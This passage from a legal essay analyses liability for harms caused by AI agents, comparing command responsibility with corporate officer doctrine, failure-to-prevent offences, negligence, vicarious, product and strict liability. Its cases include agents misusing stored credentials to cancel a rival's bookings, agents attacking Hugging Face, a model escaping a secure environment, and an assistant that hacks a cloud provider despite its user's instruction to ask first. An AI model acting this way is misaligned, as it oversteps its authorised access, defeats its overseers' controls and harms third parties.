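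A basic flaw in a rule like this is that a company usually cannot tell whether an incident reveals an increased risk of catastrophe until somebody has investigated, and the report is meant to prompt that investigation. LawAI recommends that reporting depend instead on events anyone can observe, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack. It also recommends requiring developers to preserve evidence for five years and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they gain nothing by not looking for them.

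Even where SB 53 applies, the reports it requires would probably not meet Boškoski's test, because they are unlikely to trigger an investigation. A developer need only report when the incident happened, why the law covers it, whether the model was in internal use, and a "short and plain" description of the incident. According to LawAI, SB 53 gives the California office that receives the report no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

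These gaps may close. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked for a stronger law. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would require reports within 72 hours, and that three of its four reporting triggers require no harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it among three serious bills under consideration in early December. But the state laws apply to developers of the largest models, so a freight company that merely uses one has no duty under them, however much damage its agent does.

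### What European law requires

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but LawAI shows that it may not have been required to. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that damages only data may not qualify, because "property" appears to mean physical objects.

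The European Commission's guidelines therefore add serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model. LawAI argues that this includes attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because the guidelines give the example of a model copying itself out of a secure environment. LawAI's reading is sensible for a reporting rule, but the guidelines are not binding, so a company fined for ignoring them would have a reasonable argument in court.

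Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased internal model, but the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, probably brought the whole incident within the Act. An attack by internal models alone might have fallen outside it. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a closed test.

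Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as an early warning system and a way to hold providers, and to some extent users, accountable. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but companies should check whether it still does in practice, since the 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The freight company's agents are probably not high-risk, so neither article would require the company to report the cancellations.

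### Making it safe to report

A good incident report sets out what failed, who knew and when. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor wants exactly this information. If the freight company's lawyers expect the report to become the main exhibit against the company, they will advise it to write as little as the law allows.

European law deals with part of this problem. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's template, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI raises the possibility of going further with a safe harbour like the one in aviation, which protects people who report from sanctions. The White House may be moving in that direction. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published on the news page of the software company Emergent, says that the Super Intelligence Force has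 urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents.

Full immunity would go too far, because a company could then ignore every warning and escape liability by confessing promptly. The trial judges in Blaškić rejected much the same rule for commanders. A statute could instead say that a prompt and complete report fulfils the duty to report, and is a reason for a lighter penalty if the company also failed to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could not use the report itself to prove that failure, but they could use the underlying logs and emails, which would exist without it. The freight company would then have little to gain by keeping quiet, especially if concealment were a separate offence with a heavier penalty than the original failure.

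## Choosing between the organization and its officers

Even if a court finds that the freight company controlled its agent, had reason to know of the danger and did too little about it, someone still has to be the defendant. Courts use command responsibility to convict individuals, so a legislature that borrows it must either specify which officers can be held liable for an agent or create an offence that a company can commit. American and British judges and legislators have already developed rules of both kinds for problems such as contaminated food and fraud.

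### Officers who answer for a company's violation

The closest American equivalent of command responsibility is the responsible corporate officer doctrine. It began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs, a misdemeanour under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich.

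In *United States v. Dotterweich*, the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter (1943) accepted that the Act punished people who were unaware of any wrongdoing. He reasoned that Congress chose to put the risk on those who at least had a chance to find out about the danger, because the public could not protect itself. Everyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment was guilty, and he left juries to decide who had one.

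The dissenters included Justices Frank Murphy and Wiley Rutledge, who sided with Yamashita a little over two years later. Murphy objected that Dotterweich had neither taken part in the shipments nor known of them. He thought guilt "ought not lightly to be imputed" to such a person, and wanted Congress to say so clearly first.

In 1975 the court applied the doctrine to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to him in April 1970 about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors found rodents in Baltimore in late 1971, and found contaminated food there again in March 1972. Acme pleaded guilty. Park testified that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates and could have done nothing more constructive. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined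 him $50 on each of five counts.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), Chief Justice Burger wrote the majority opinion upholding the conviction. Prosecutors have a case if they show that an officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he did not. An officer who claims he was "powerless" must produce some evidence of this, but the government still has to prove his power beyond reasonable doubt. Burger added in a footnote that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, that would not mean he couldn't deal with basic hygiene in 16 warehouses. Similarly, the head of the freight company can't read 20,000 tasks a day, but can order the stored credentials moved out of the agents' reach.

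Like command responsibility, the doctrine requires control and a failure to act, but it does not require knowledge. Knowledge mattered in Park's trial only as evidence. The 1970 letter showed that he had reason, before the Baltimore inspections, to distrust his system of delegation.

The doctrine is attractive for AI agents mainly because the Food Act's basic offence requires no guilty mind. Storing food in a rat-infested building is a violation whether a clerk or a computer program chose the building, so there is an underlying offence either way. A legislature could similarly make it a violation, regardless of intent, for a company's agent to use credentials without permission. The doctrine does not cover this today because the main federal hacking statute requires unauthorized access to be intentional.

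Under the Food Act, resellers could also escape the criminal penalties if they had received the goods in good faith, with a signed guaranty from the supplier that the goods were not adulterated. Developers could give deployers a similar guaranty that they had disclosed every type of model misconduct they knew of. The guaranty would protect the freight company if the developer had hidden the model's tendency to use stored credentials, but not if the company knew of the tendency and left the credentials in place anyway.

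Overreach is a serious risk with this doctrine. Park's fine was only $250, but the Act allowed a year in prison for a first offence and three for a repeat. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, would have required proof of at least ordinary negligence. He thought the trial judge had in effect told jurors to convict Park if they found him guilty. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors did not claim that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

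### Directors' duty to keep watch

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a civil rule about supervision. It comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had pleaded guilty to mail fraud over its payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the fraud. The judge approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for reporting problems to them. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or set one up and consciously failed to oversee it.

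For years these claims almost never got past the first stage. But in 2019 the same court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received positive tests for listeria, but the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. In 2023 a lower Delaware court held in a case about McDonald's that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility.

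The knowledge standard is close to conscious disregard, which favors defendants. But it has an advantage over Article 28(b), because directors who never arranged to receive any reports cannot use their resulting ignorance as a defense. If the freight company's business depends on its 400 agents and its board has never asked for a report on them, the directors face some risk of liability. A minimal reporting system would probably protect them, though, because the shareholders have to show bad faith.

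Directors owe this duty to the company, which receives any damages. If the freight company compensated the other firm for its $600,000 loss, the freight company's shareholders might try to recover that sum from the directors. The other firm could not sue the directors for breaching the duty. Murphy seems to have had something like this in mind in Dotterweich's case, when he suggested that an officer might properly answer to the company and its stockholders for negligence and mismanagement. The duty protects investors, so it is a weak substitute for command responsibility, which exists to protect the people whom subordinates might harm.

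### Whether an AI agent can commit fraud for a company

Britain's failure-to-prevent offences make the organization itself the defendant. The newest covers fraud and was introduced on 1 September 2025, according to EMM Legal's *Failure to prevent fraud*. The UK government's *Guidance for the offence of failure to prevent fraud* traces the offence to a 2022 Law Commission paper on how to hold companies to account for serious crimes.

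Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organization is guilty of an offence and can be fined if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit the organization or someone it serves. Prosecutors need not show that the organization controlled the fraudster or that any senior person knew of the fraud. The organization has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was unreasonable to expect any.

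Suppose the freight company's agent logs into the port's system as the other firm and says that firm no longer needs its berths, so that the freight company can have them. A clerk who did this dishonestly would probably commit fraud, since English law recognizes false representations to machines as well as to people. The agent seems to fit part of the definition of an associate, which covers anyone who "performs services for or on behalf of the body". Under the Act, courts must decide whether someone performs such services from all the circumstances, not just the legal relationship.

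The argument then fails for two reasons. An associate must be a "person", and the law does not treat an AI agent as one. The associate must also commit fraud, which requires dishonesty, knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue, and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), a law firm article, stresses that prosecutors must prove the underlying fraud to the criminal standard, even if nobody prosecutes the fraudster. Parliament could declare AI agents to be associated persons, but that alone would not be enough, because the agents still could not be dishonest.

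WilmerHale looks for a human fraudster. In its example, an AI system drafts a stock-market announcement that a project has become a profitable contract. The finance director knows that nobody has signed the contract but approves the draft to raise the share price, assuming that the company can later blame a system failure. Investigators would look at what the director knew and checked, and whether the prompts were likely to produce an optimistic answer. Training on the limits of AI would help show that the company had reasonable procedures, but would also make it harder for the director to claim to have trusted the draft.

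If the director is guilty, the company faces wider liability than section 199 imposes. Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has made an organization guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within his or her actual or apparent authority. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), this applies to companies of all sizes and allows no compliance defence. A senior manager must be "an individual", however, so an AI agent would not qualify even if it ran the freight company's whole booking operation. The company can therefore be guilty because of a director's dishonest decision, whatever precautions it took, but it is not guilty under either section if it leaves the same decision to software and no human acts dishonestly.

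Settlements also carry some risk of overreach. WilmerHale observes that companies that settle bribery cases can accept that the underlying offence took place, without a jury testing each element. A company anxious to avoid a trial might similarly concede a "fraud" by its AI agent that no prosecutor could have proved.

### Slabe's proposed offence

Slabe takes section 199 as a template but removes both the associated person and the fraud. A trial would have three steps:

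1. Prosecutors prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold fixed in the statute. They do not have to show that the system knew or intended anything.
2. Prosecutors prove that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes putting it to use inside the company as well as releasing it to the public.
3. The court convicts unless the company proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

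Slabe prefers this to Diamantis's idea of treating an AI system's conduct as the company's own. Under that approach, the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt, and courts would have to infer a guilty mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which may be hard to prove.

The threshold in the first step needs careful drafting. If it were $1 million, a single $600,000 loss would fall below it. The freight company's routine incidents cost $24,000 a day in total, so they would pass $1 million on the 42nd day if added together, and never if counted separately. Whether a case met the threshold would also depend partly on luck. Slabe regrets that no criminal court could hear the evidence about OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's precautions in 2026, but he also says the damage was contained, so a high threshold would have kept those cases out of his court too. An offence of running dangerous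 agents without adequate safeguards would not depend on the damage. Slabe mentions a precedent in American banking law, under which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 over its failure to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering.

The second step matters most to the freight company. Slabe's wording fits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which were testing their own models, but the freight company bought its model. The seller developed that model and deployed it by releasing it to the public, so the seller would have to defend its precautions. Prosecutors could not charge the freight company, even though it left a port credential accessible to the agents. A prosecutor might argue that the company had developed its own AI system by connecting the model to tools and writing its instructions, but criminal courts usually resolve such doubts in the defendant's favour, and Slabe's article is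 plainly about AI laboratories.

A legislature that wants to cover deployers should write "developed *or* deployed" and judge each company on the precautions within its power. The seller would have to show that it had tested the model and told customers about known misconduct. The freight company would have to explain why it had not spent $500 a day to move the stored credentials, and it would probably lose.

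That one-word change would also bring in many small businesses. Section 199 excludes them by applying only to organizations that meet two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, or more than 250 employees. Headcount is a poor measure here, because a company that replaces staff with agents looks smaller as its capacity to do harm grows. The number or value of the transactions its agents handle would be better.

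*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post, proposes the simpler rule that whoever runs a model is liable for what it does, in criminal as well as civil law. If Google ran another company's model on its own hardware, Google would be responsible. In the freight case, this would seem to make the developer liable if it hosts the model and the freight company liable if it runs its own copy. The credential that caused the trouble would be in the same place either way, so the rule would often punish a company that could not have prevented the harm.

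The table compares these rules with command responsibility.

| Rule | Who answers | Control | Knowledge | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | A superior | Effective control | Varies from actual knowledge to "should have known" | Did not take necessary and reasonable measures |
| Responsible corporate officer | An officer | Authority to prevent or correct the violation | None | Did not prevent or promptly correct it |
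| Delaware oversight duty | Directors and officers, in a civil suit | Follows from the office | Bad faith | Set up no reporting system, or ignored it |
| Section 199 | A large organization | An association with the fraudster | None for the organization, but the fraudster must be dishonest | Cannot prove that it had reasonable procedures |
| Slabe's proposal | A company that developed and deployed the system | Follows from developing and deploying | None | Cannot prove that it took reasonable precautions |

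None of the domestic rules includes every element of command responsibility. The criminal rules do not make knowledge a separate requirement, but it is still partly relevant to Slabe's defence, because whether a precaution is reasonable depends on the risks the company knew of or should have found.

### When the blame falls on a junior employee

Critics of officer liability doubt that it would reach the people at the top. Elish developed the moral crumple zone partly from the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had hardly practised for. All 228 people on board died, and much of the blame fell on the pilots. Medsker and Virmani (2026) see a similar danger in AI. In *The accountability vacuum*, they argue that supposedly autonomous systems often rely on hidden workers, such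 as data annotators and junior operators on short-term contracts, and that companies profit from the appearance of autonomy while exposing those workers to liability.

At the freight company, the obvious person to prosecute is the reviewer who approved the first cancellation. If the company spread its review budget over all 20,000 tasks, the reviewer had about 14 seconds to decide. A prosecutor could truthfully say that the reviewer had the power to stop the cancellation, but could not say the same of the executive who set the budget, because the executive was not there.

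That would be a misuse of the doctrine, which is supposed to hold superiors responsible. Park's prosecutor told the jury that if anyone was going to change Acme's system, it was Park's job to do so, but the freight company's reviewer could not change the number of seconds allowed for each task. A statute could make this explicit by limiting officer liability to senior managers, whom section 250 defines as individuals who play a significant role in deciding how a substantial part of the organization's activities is run. Osborne Clarke notes that this depends on real influence over decisions, not on job titles. The definition would therefore exclude both the reviewer and the "director of AI agents" who cannot revoke a credential without another department's approval. The company could still dismiss either of them, and a prosecutor could still charge them with some other offence.

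Psychological research gives a further reason to put some responsibility on senior people. *Command Responsibility in Military AI Contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) discusses an experiment in which people in Japan, Germany and the United States judged commanders whose missions ended in a war crime. Participants held a commander who sent an autonomous weapon at least as responsible as one who sent a human pilot, but less responsible than they held the pilot. So when the weapon replaced the pilot, part of the blame the pilot would have borne went to nobody.

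In another experiment, volunteers took turns ordering someone else to give painful electric shocks, obeying such orders, and acting on their own. To measure their sense of agency, or how strongly they felt they had caused an outcome, the researchers asked them to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People perceive that interval as shorter when they feel they caused the effect. Volunteers had a weaker sense of agency when they gave or obeyed orders than when they acted on their own. Managers who delegate work to AI agents may similarly feel less responsible for it, and so supervise it less carefully.

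Oimann and Salatino do not think this excuses anyone. The law already holds commanders responsible for soldiers' crimes, whether or not they feel responsible, to make them supervise properly. Extending the doctrine to AI would serve the same purpose, and this is the main benefit of doing so. They warn that calling the machine a subordinate may encourage its superiors to make it a scapegoat, and then to use machines more than they should because it is safer for them personally. WilmerHale's finance director was relying on such a scapegoat when planning to blame a system failure.

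The risk seems greatest where the law describes the agent as the wrongdoer. It is smaller where the offence concerns the company's own precautions, because blaming the agent is then no defence. The evidence is mixed, since in a later experiment commanders rated themselves as *more* responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a person. Volunteers in laboratory experiments involving shocks may also behave differently from managers with quarterly targets.

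### Who pays a corporate fine

Charging the company avoids the need to identify a responsible individual, but it can punish people who had no part in the offence. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation*, a student note in the William & Mary Law Review, discusses PG&E, a Californian utility whose poorly maintained power line started a deadly wildfire. According to the note, customers ultimately bore the cost, and neither they nor most employees had chosen to leave the line in that state. The note concludes that the law should blame only the natural persons who made such choices.

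The objection is fair as far as fines go, but it is less persuasive about shareholders than about customers. Shareholders receive the savings when a company skips a precaution, so it is not obviously unjust for them to lose some of the money later. A fine also has to be large enough to deter. The freight company would save $182,500 a year by leaving the stored credentials where they were. If it had a one-in-ten chance each year of being convicted, and considered only the fine, any fine below $1,825,000 would cost less on average than the precaution. In 1938 a congressional committee complained that some manufacturers saw the old food and drug penalties as "a license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business".

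Slabe replies that a court can do more than fine a convicted company. It could order the company to withdraw a model or a capability, or put it on probation and supervise a new compliance programme. These orders address the danger directly and are harder to pass on to customers than a fine. Ordering the freight company to move its credentials would protect other firms at a cost of $500 a day, whatever happened to its share price.

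Blaming only individuals would also miss some failures. At the freight company, the tester, the engineer and the manager who each knew one part of the danger may not deserve criminal convictions, but a company that never put those parts together was badly run. A corporate offence can cover that failure, while officer liability can cover it only if a senior manager was supposed to arrange the launch review and did not.

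### A careful company that cannot prove it

Slabe would require the company to prove that it took precautions, because the company holds the evidence. This argument is strong after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, where outsiders depended on OpenAI for the transcripts. But a court could then convict a company that had probably been careless, even if there was a real possibility that it had not.

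Suppose prosecutors bring 100 cases, and the evidence in each leaves the judges 60% sure that the company was careless. Under Slabe's rule all 100 companies lose, because none has shown that it was probably careful. If the 60% is accurate, about 40 of them took reasonable precautions. If prosecutors instead had to prove carelessness beyond reasonable doubt, all 100 would be acquitted, including about 60 that were careless. Moving the burden of proof only replaces overreach against careful companies with an accountability gap for careless ones, or the reverse.

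Slabe thinks a responsible laboratory "would have little to worry about". This is too confident while it is unclear under current standards how much testing is enough. The claim is especially doubtful for a smaller deployer without a laboratory's staff and records.

Park's case supports leaving the burden of proof with prosecutors while requiring the company to produce records of its precautions. A company with good records would then get the benefit of any real doubt about whether its safeguards were sufficient.

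### Whether carelessness deserves a conviction

Slabe accepts that his proposal is in substance a negligence offence. He rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. A milder version of this argument applies to his own offence. If the same conviction covers a company that ignored months of alarms and one that ran 2,000 test tasks when a court thought 3,000 were reasonable, the public learns little from it.

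In reply, Slabe can point to offences he helped introduce in Australia, which carry up to 25 years in prison for officers whose negligence causes a death at work. Few people think the stigma of such a conviction is misplaced. Whether stigma is deserved seems to depend on how bad the carelessness was and how much harm it did, and a statute can set a higher standard for both. Canada's Criminal Code does so for carelessness. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, an organization's guilt in negligence offences depends on whether the responsible senior officers departed *markedly* from the standard of care.

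Under that requirement, leaving the credentials in place after ten days of logged incidents might well be criminal. Misjudging how large a test to run before launch would not be, and a regulator could deal with it through an ordinary penalty. In Dotterweich's case, Murphy was concerned about convicting a person who had no warning that the law applied to him. A statute that names deployers and defines the standard would address much of that concern.

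### Charging the company and an officer together

A legislature can make both the company and its senior managers liable. The corporate offence should probably come first, because the company holds the records and can repair the system, and because serious failures may not be any one person's doing. A senior manager who had real power to correct the failing and reason to know about it could also be liable. This knowledge requirement would make prosecutors prove more than they must under the rule in Park's case, which seems right where the penalty could include prison.

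The statute should also say whether one conviction depends on the other. In Dotterweich's case the jury convicted him without agreeing about the company, and Frankfurter accepted the verdict even if the jurors simply wanted the responsible individual to suffer instead of adding to the company's cost of doing business. An AI statute should not allow an officer to be convicted unless the company is too. If the freight company's precautions were reasonable, its chief executive cannot have failed by not adding more. But the statute should allow the company to be convicted even when no manager is guilty.

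## Comparing the result with negligence, vicarious and strict liability

Convicting the freight company or its managers would not return the other firm's $600,000, because fines normally go to the state. To get its money back, the firm would have to sue. It might use any of several civil law rules, most of which require less proof than command responsibility does. The rules differ mainly in who pays when nobody was careless.

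### Negligence

A company is liable in negligence if it owed the claimant a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Developers as well as deployers can be liable. The claimant only has to show that each element is more likely than not, and does not have to prove a crime, a subordinate or effective control. If everyone took reasonable care, or the harm was unforeseeable, the victim bears the loss.

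American courts often judge care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. For the freight company, moving the stored credentials would cost $500 a day and prevent 80% of eight daily incidents costing $3,000 each, saving $19,200 a day, so leaving the credentials in place was careless.

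Some scholars think ordinary negligence law can handle AI agents. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) criticizes the common assumption that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing rules to handle. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey) argues that courts can often avoid the "black box" problem by asking whether the defendant behaved reasonably. That is plausible for the freight company, because a court doesn't need to understand the model to see that leaving a password within reach was a mistake.

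Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. If the freight company moved the credentials and added the approval step, it would still have about 0.16 incidents a day. If one incident in a hundred costs another firm $600,000, the average incident costs $9,000. The remaining incidents would therefore cost about $1,440 a day, or $526,000 a year, all of which the victims would pay under negligence.

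The other firm's negligence claim also faces an obstacle unrelated to AI, because English and American courts usually refuse damages for purely financial loss unless the two sides had some special relationship. The firm's loss is purely financial because the agent cancelled bookings and did not damage its ships or cargo. Courts are more willing to compensate such losses when the defendant caused them deliberately, but the firm would then have to identify somebody who intended the cancellations.

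### Vicarious liability and Diamantis's proposal

Vicarious liability, which American lawyers call respondeat superior, makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however well the employer supervised them. The claimant has to prove that the employee committed a wrong and that it was connected with the job. If the rule covered AI agents, deployers would pay for much of the harm that nobody could have foreseen.

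Vicarious liability does not cover AI agents at present. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that the employee must have committed a tort, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. Command responsibility has the same problem in criminal law, where the underlying offence is missing. A court could treat the agent as if it were human and ask whether its act would then have been a tort. But the article warns that this fiction will become strained as agents do things no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once.

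Diamantis would avoid the fiction by treating the system's conduct as the company's own. This "beneficial-control account", summarized on Oxford Law Blogs (2020), applies when a company controls an algorithm and seeks to benefit from it. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) moves closer to employment law by treating a company as the employer of any algorithm that it substantially controls and substantially benefits from. The company is then liable as if the algorithm were a human employee.

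The change in wording could matter early in a deployment. An agent that causes harm on its first day has probably not yet produced substantial benefits, although the company was seeking them. A statute should use the earlier wording, so that the freight company would be liable from launch and could not avoid liability by showing that its agents had lost money.

Treating the agent as an employee helps the other firm with the problem of intention, because an employer might well be liable if a clerk deliberately cancelled a competitor's bookings. It is less helpful when the alleged wrong is carelessness. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, who gives a qualified defence of negligence, identifies a "baseline problem" with artificial negligence. A court could find the freight company's agent careless if it compared the agent with a careful clerk, who would never use another firm's password, but not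 if it compared the agent with an ordinary AI agent, which might do so in 0.04% of tasks.

A Singapore court faced a simpler version of this problem in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*, which IMDA discusses. A glitch had led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Whether the trades were binding depended partly on whether one side had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what that side's programmer had known when writing the program, and upheld the trades. With an AI agent, the programmer may never have considered the act. IMDA's working group saw that a company could then disclaim responsibility because its agent had behaved unexpectedly, which Diamantis's rule would prevent.

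Employers also have a defence when an employee causes harm while on private business, such as a delivery driver who hits someone on the way to visit a friend. This defence should rarely succeed for AI agents, because nearly everything an agent does is an attempt, sometimes a bizarre one, at a task it received. The defence would be more plausible for the OpenAI agents that took assignments from one another, but even they were mostly trying to score well on an exercise that OpenAI had set.

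Huberman, another legal scholar, would make human and corporate deployers vicariously liable for harm that autonomous machines cause in the course of deployment. Huberman classes the machines as legal agents without legal personhood, so they could commit wrongs on a company's behalf without having rights or property. Diamantis (2023) is more cautious, and found in *Vicarious Liability for AI* that most of the available models failed to meet criteria for such a rule, including good outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of adoption.

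A rule of this kind is probably the best fit for deployers when the aim is compensation. It requires control but not knowledge or failure to act, the two elements of command responsibility that are hardest for a victim to prove. Diamantis would also apply it in criminal cases, which is much harder to justify because a court could then convict even a careful company.

### Product liability and the new EU directive

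Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. The claimant has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not who in the company was careless. In principle this suits AI agents. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that they resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume.

In the United States, the usual test for a defective design has since 1998 weighed the design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability, according to Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Under this test, the other firm would have to show that the developer could reasonably have built a model that left stored credentials alone. If no developer knew how to do that, the firm would probably lose.

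The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so it would not apply to agents that the freight company launched earlier. To make proof easier, it lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

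Most of the directive's obligations fall on manufacturers, so an ordinary deployer is outside it. But the term "manufacturer" also covers someone who develops a product for their own use or substantially modifies an existing one. A freight company that connected a model to its own tools and wrote the model's instructions might therefore count as the manufacturer of the resulting system, whereas one that subscribed to a finished booking agent would not.

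None of this would help the other firm, because only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own. Hugging Face and PocketOS could not have claimed for their losses in 2026 even if the directive had already applied. The directive is a serious reform for someone whose household robot starts a fire, but it does little about the mostly commercial harms that AI agents have caused so far.

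It does not always make the manufacturer pay for unforeseeable harm either. A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances, so the same accident could have different results in two European countries.

According to Ramakrishnan, another limit of product law is that it is hard to apply to models used only inside the company that made them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model.

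### Strict liability and Weil's proposals

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm caused by an activity even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant has to prove only that the activity took place and caused the harm. Courts reserve strict liability for unusual dangers. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Some members of IMDA's group saw the escaping water as a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others were wary of calling AI agents a "dangerous thing".

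In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue for strict liability in the United States, mainly because advanced AI poses some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully eliminate. Such a risk is part of the American test for an abnormally dangerous activity, but so are a highly significant risk of *physical* harm and the activity not being in common use. Testing an experimental hacking model might come close enough to meeting this test for a court to extend strict liability to it, but booking freight with a commercial model would not.

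A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has a clearer threshold for strict liability. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable if those models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Deployers would not be liable. At one $600,000 loss every 12 or 13 days, the freight company's agents would do about $17.5 million of damage in a year, less than 2% of the $1 billion threshold.

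*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for AI harms across the board, calling it a "siren song". That seems right for agents in general, since a program that drafts invoices is not dangerous in the way dynamite is. But strict liability would not necessarily stop useful activity. Under it, the freight company would pay about $1,440 a day for the incidents that remained after it took precautions. If its agents earn it $20,000 a day more than clerks would, it will keep using them. If they earn it only $1,000 more, the harm they do to others exceeds that gain, and strict liability gives the company a reason to go back to clerks.

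Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made the most sustained case for using liability to control AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) rejected the view that lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until regulators act. After this year's incidents, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil 2026) called for three legal changes to make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

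Catastrophic risks are a problem for every liability rule because a company cannot pay more than it has. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil addresses this problem by starting with near misses. A misaligned system that reveals its misalignment by doing modest damage will probably be shut down, but a more capable one might behave well until it could do much more harm. Ordinary damages cover only the modest harm, so a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposes adding punitive damages when a small harm could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe.

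Suppose one in every 1,000 incidents of some kind becomes a $500 billion catastrophe, and the company responsible could pay at most $10 billion. The remaining $490 billion, spread over the 1,000 incidents, comes to about $490 million each. A company that had to pay this after every near miss would have a strong reason to prevent near misses.

The weakness is the figure of one in 1,000, because nobody has observed enough AI catastrophes to estimate it. If the true figure were one in 10,000, the right sum would be $49 million. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, so applying them to a careful company would be a large change. Still, leaving out the extra damages amounts to assuming that the risk of catastrophe is zero, which is surely a worse guess. For the freight company, the addition should be close to nothing, because a cancelled booking is weak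 evidence of a risk of disaster.

### How Singapore's lawyers judged a straying agent

IMDA's working group applied negligence and strict liability to a hypothetical case. Company Y sells a personal assistant that can use a web browser as a person would. Alice gives the assistant a link to a document that contains her phone number and card details and is stored with cloud provider Z. She tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

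Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers instead. Z suffers extra downtime and financial loss, and the agent accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers become victims of identity theft. According to the agent's written reasoning, it recognized that the break-in was a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

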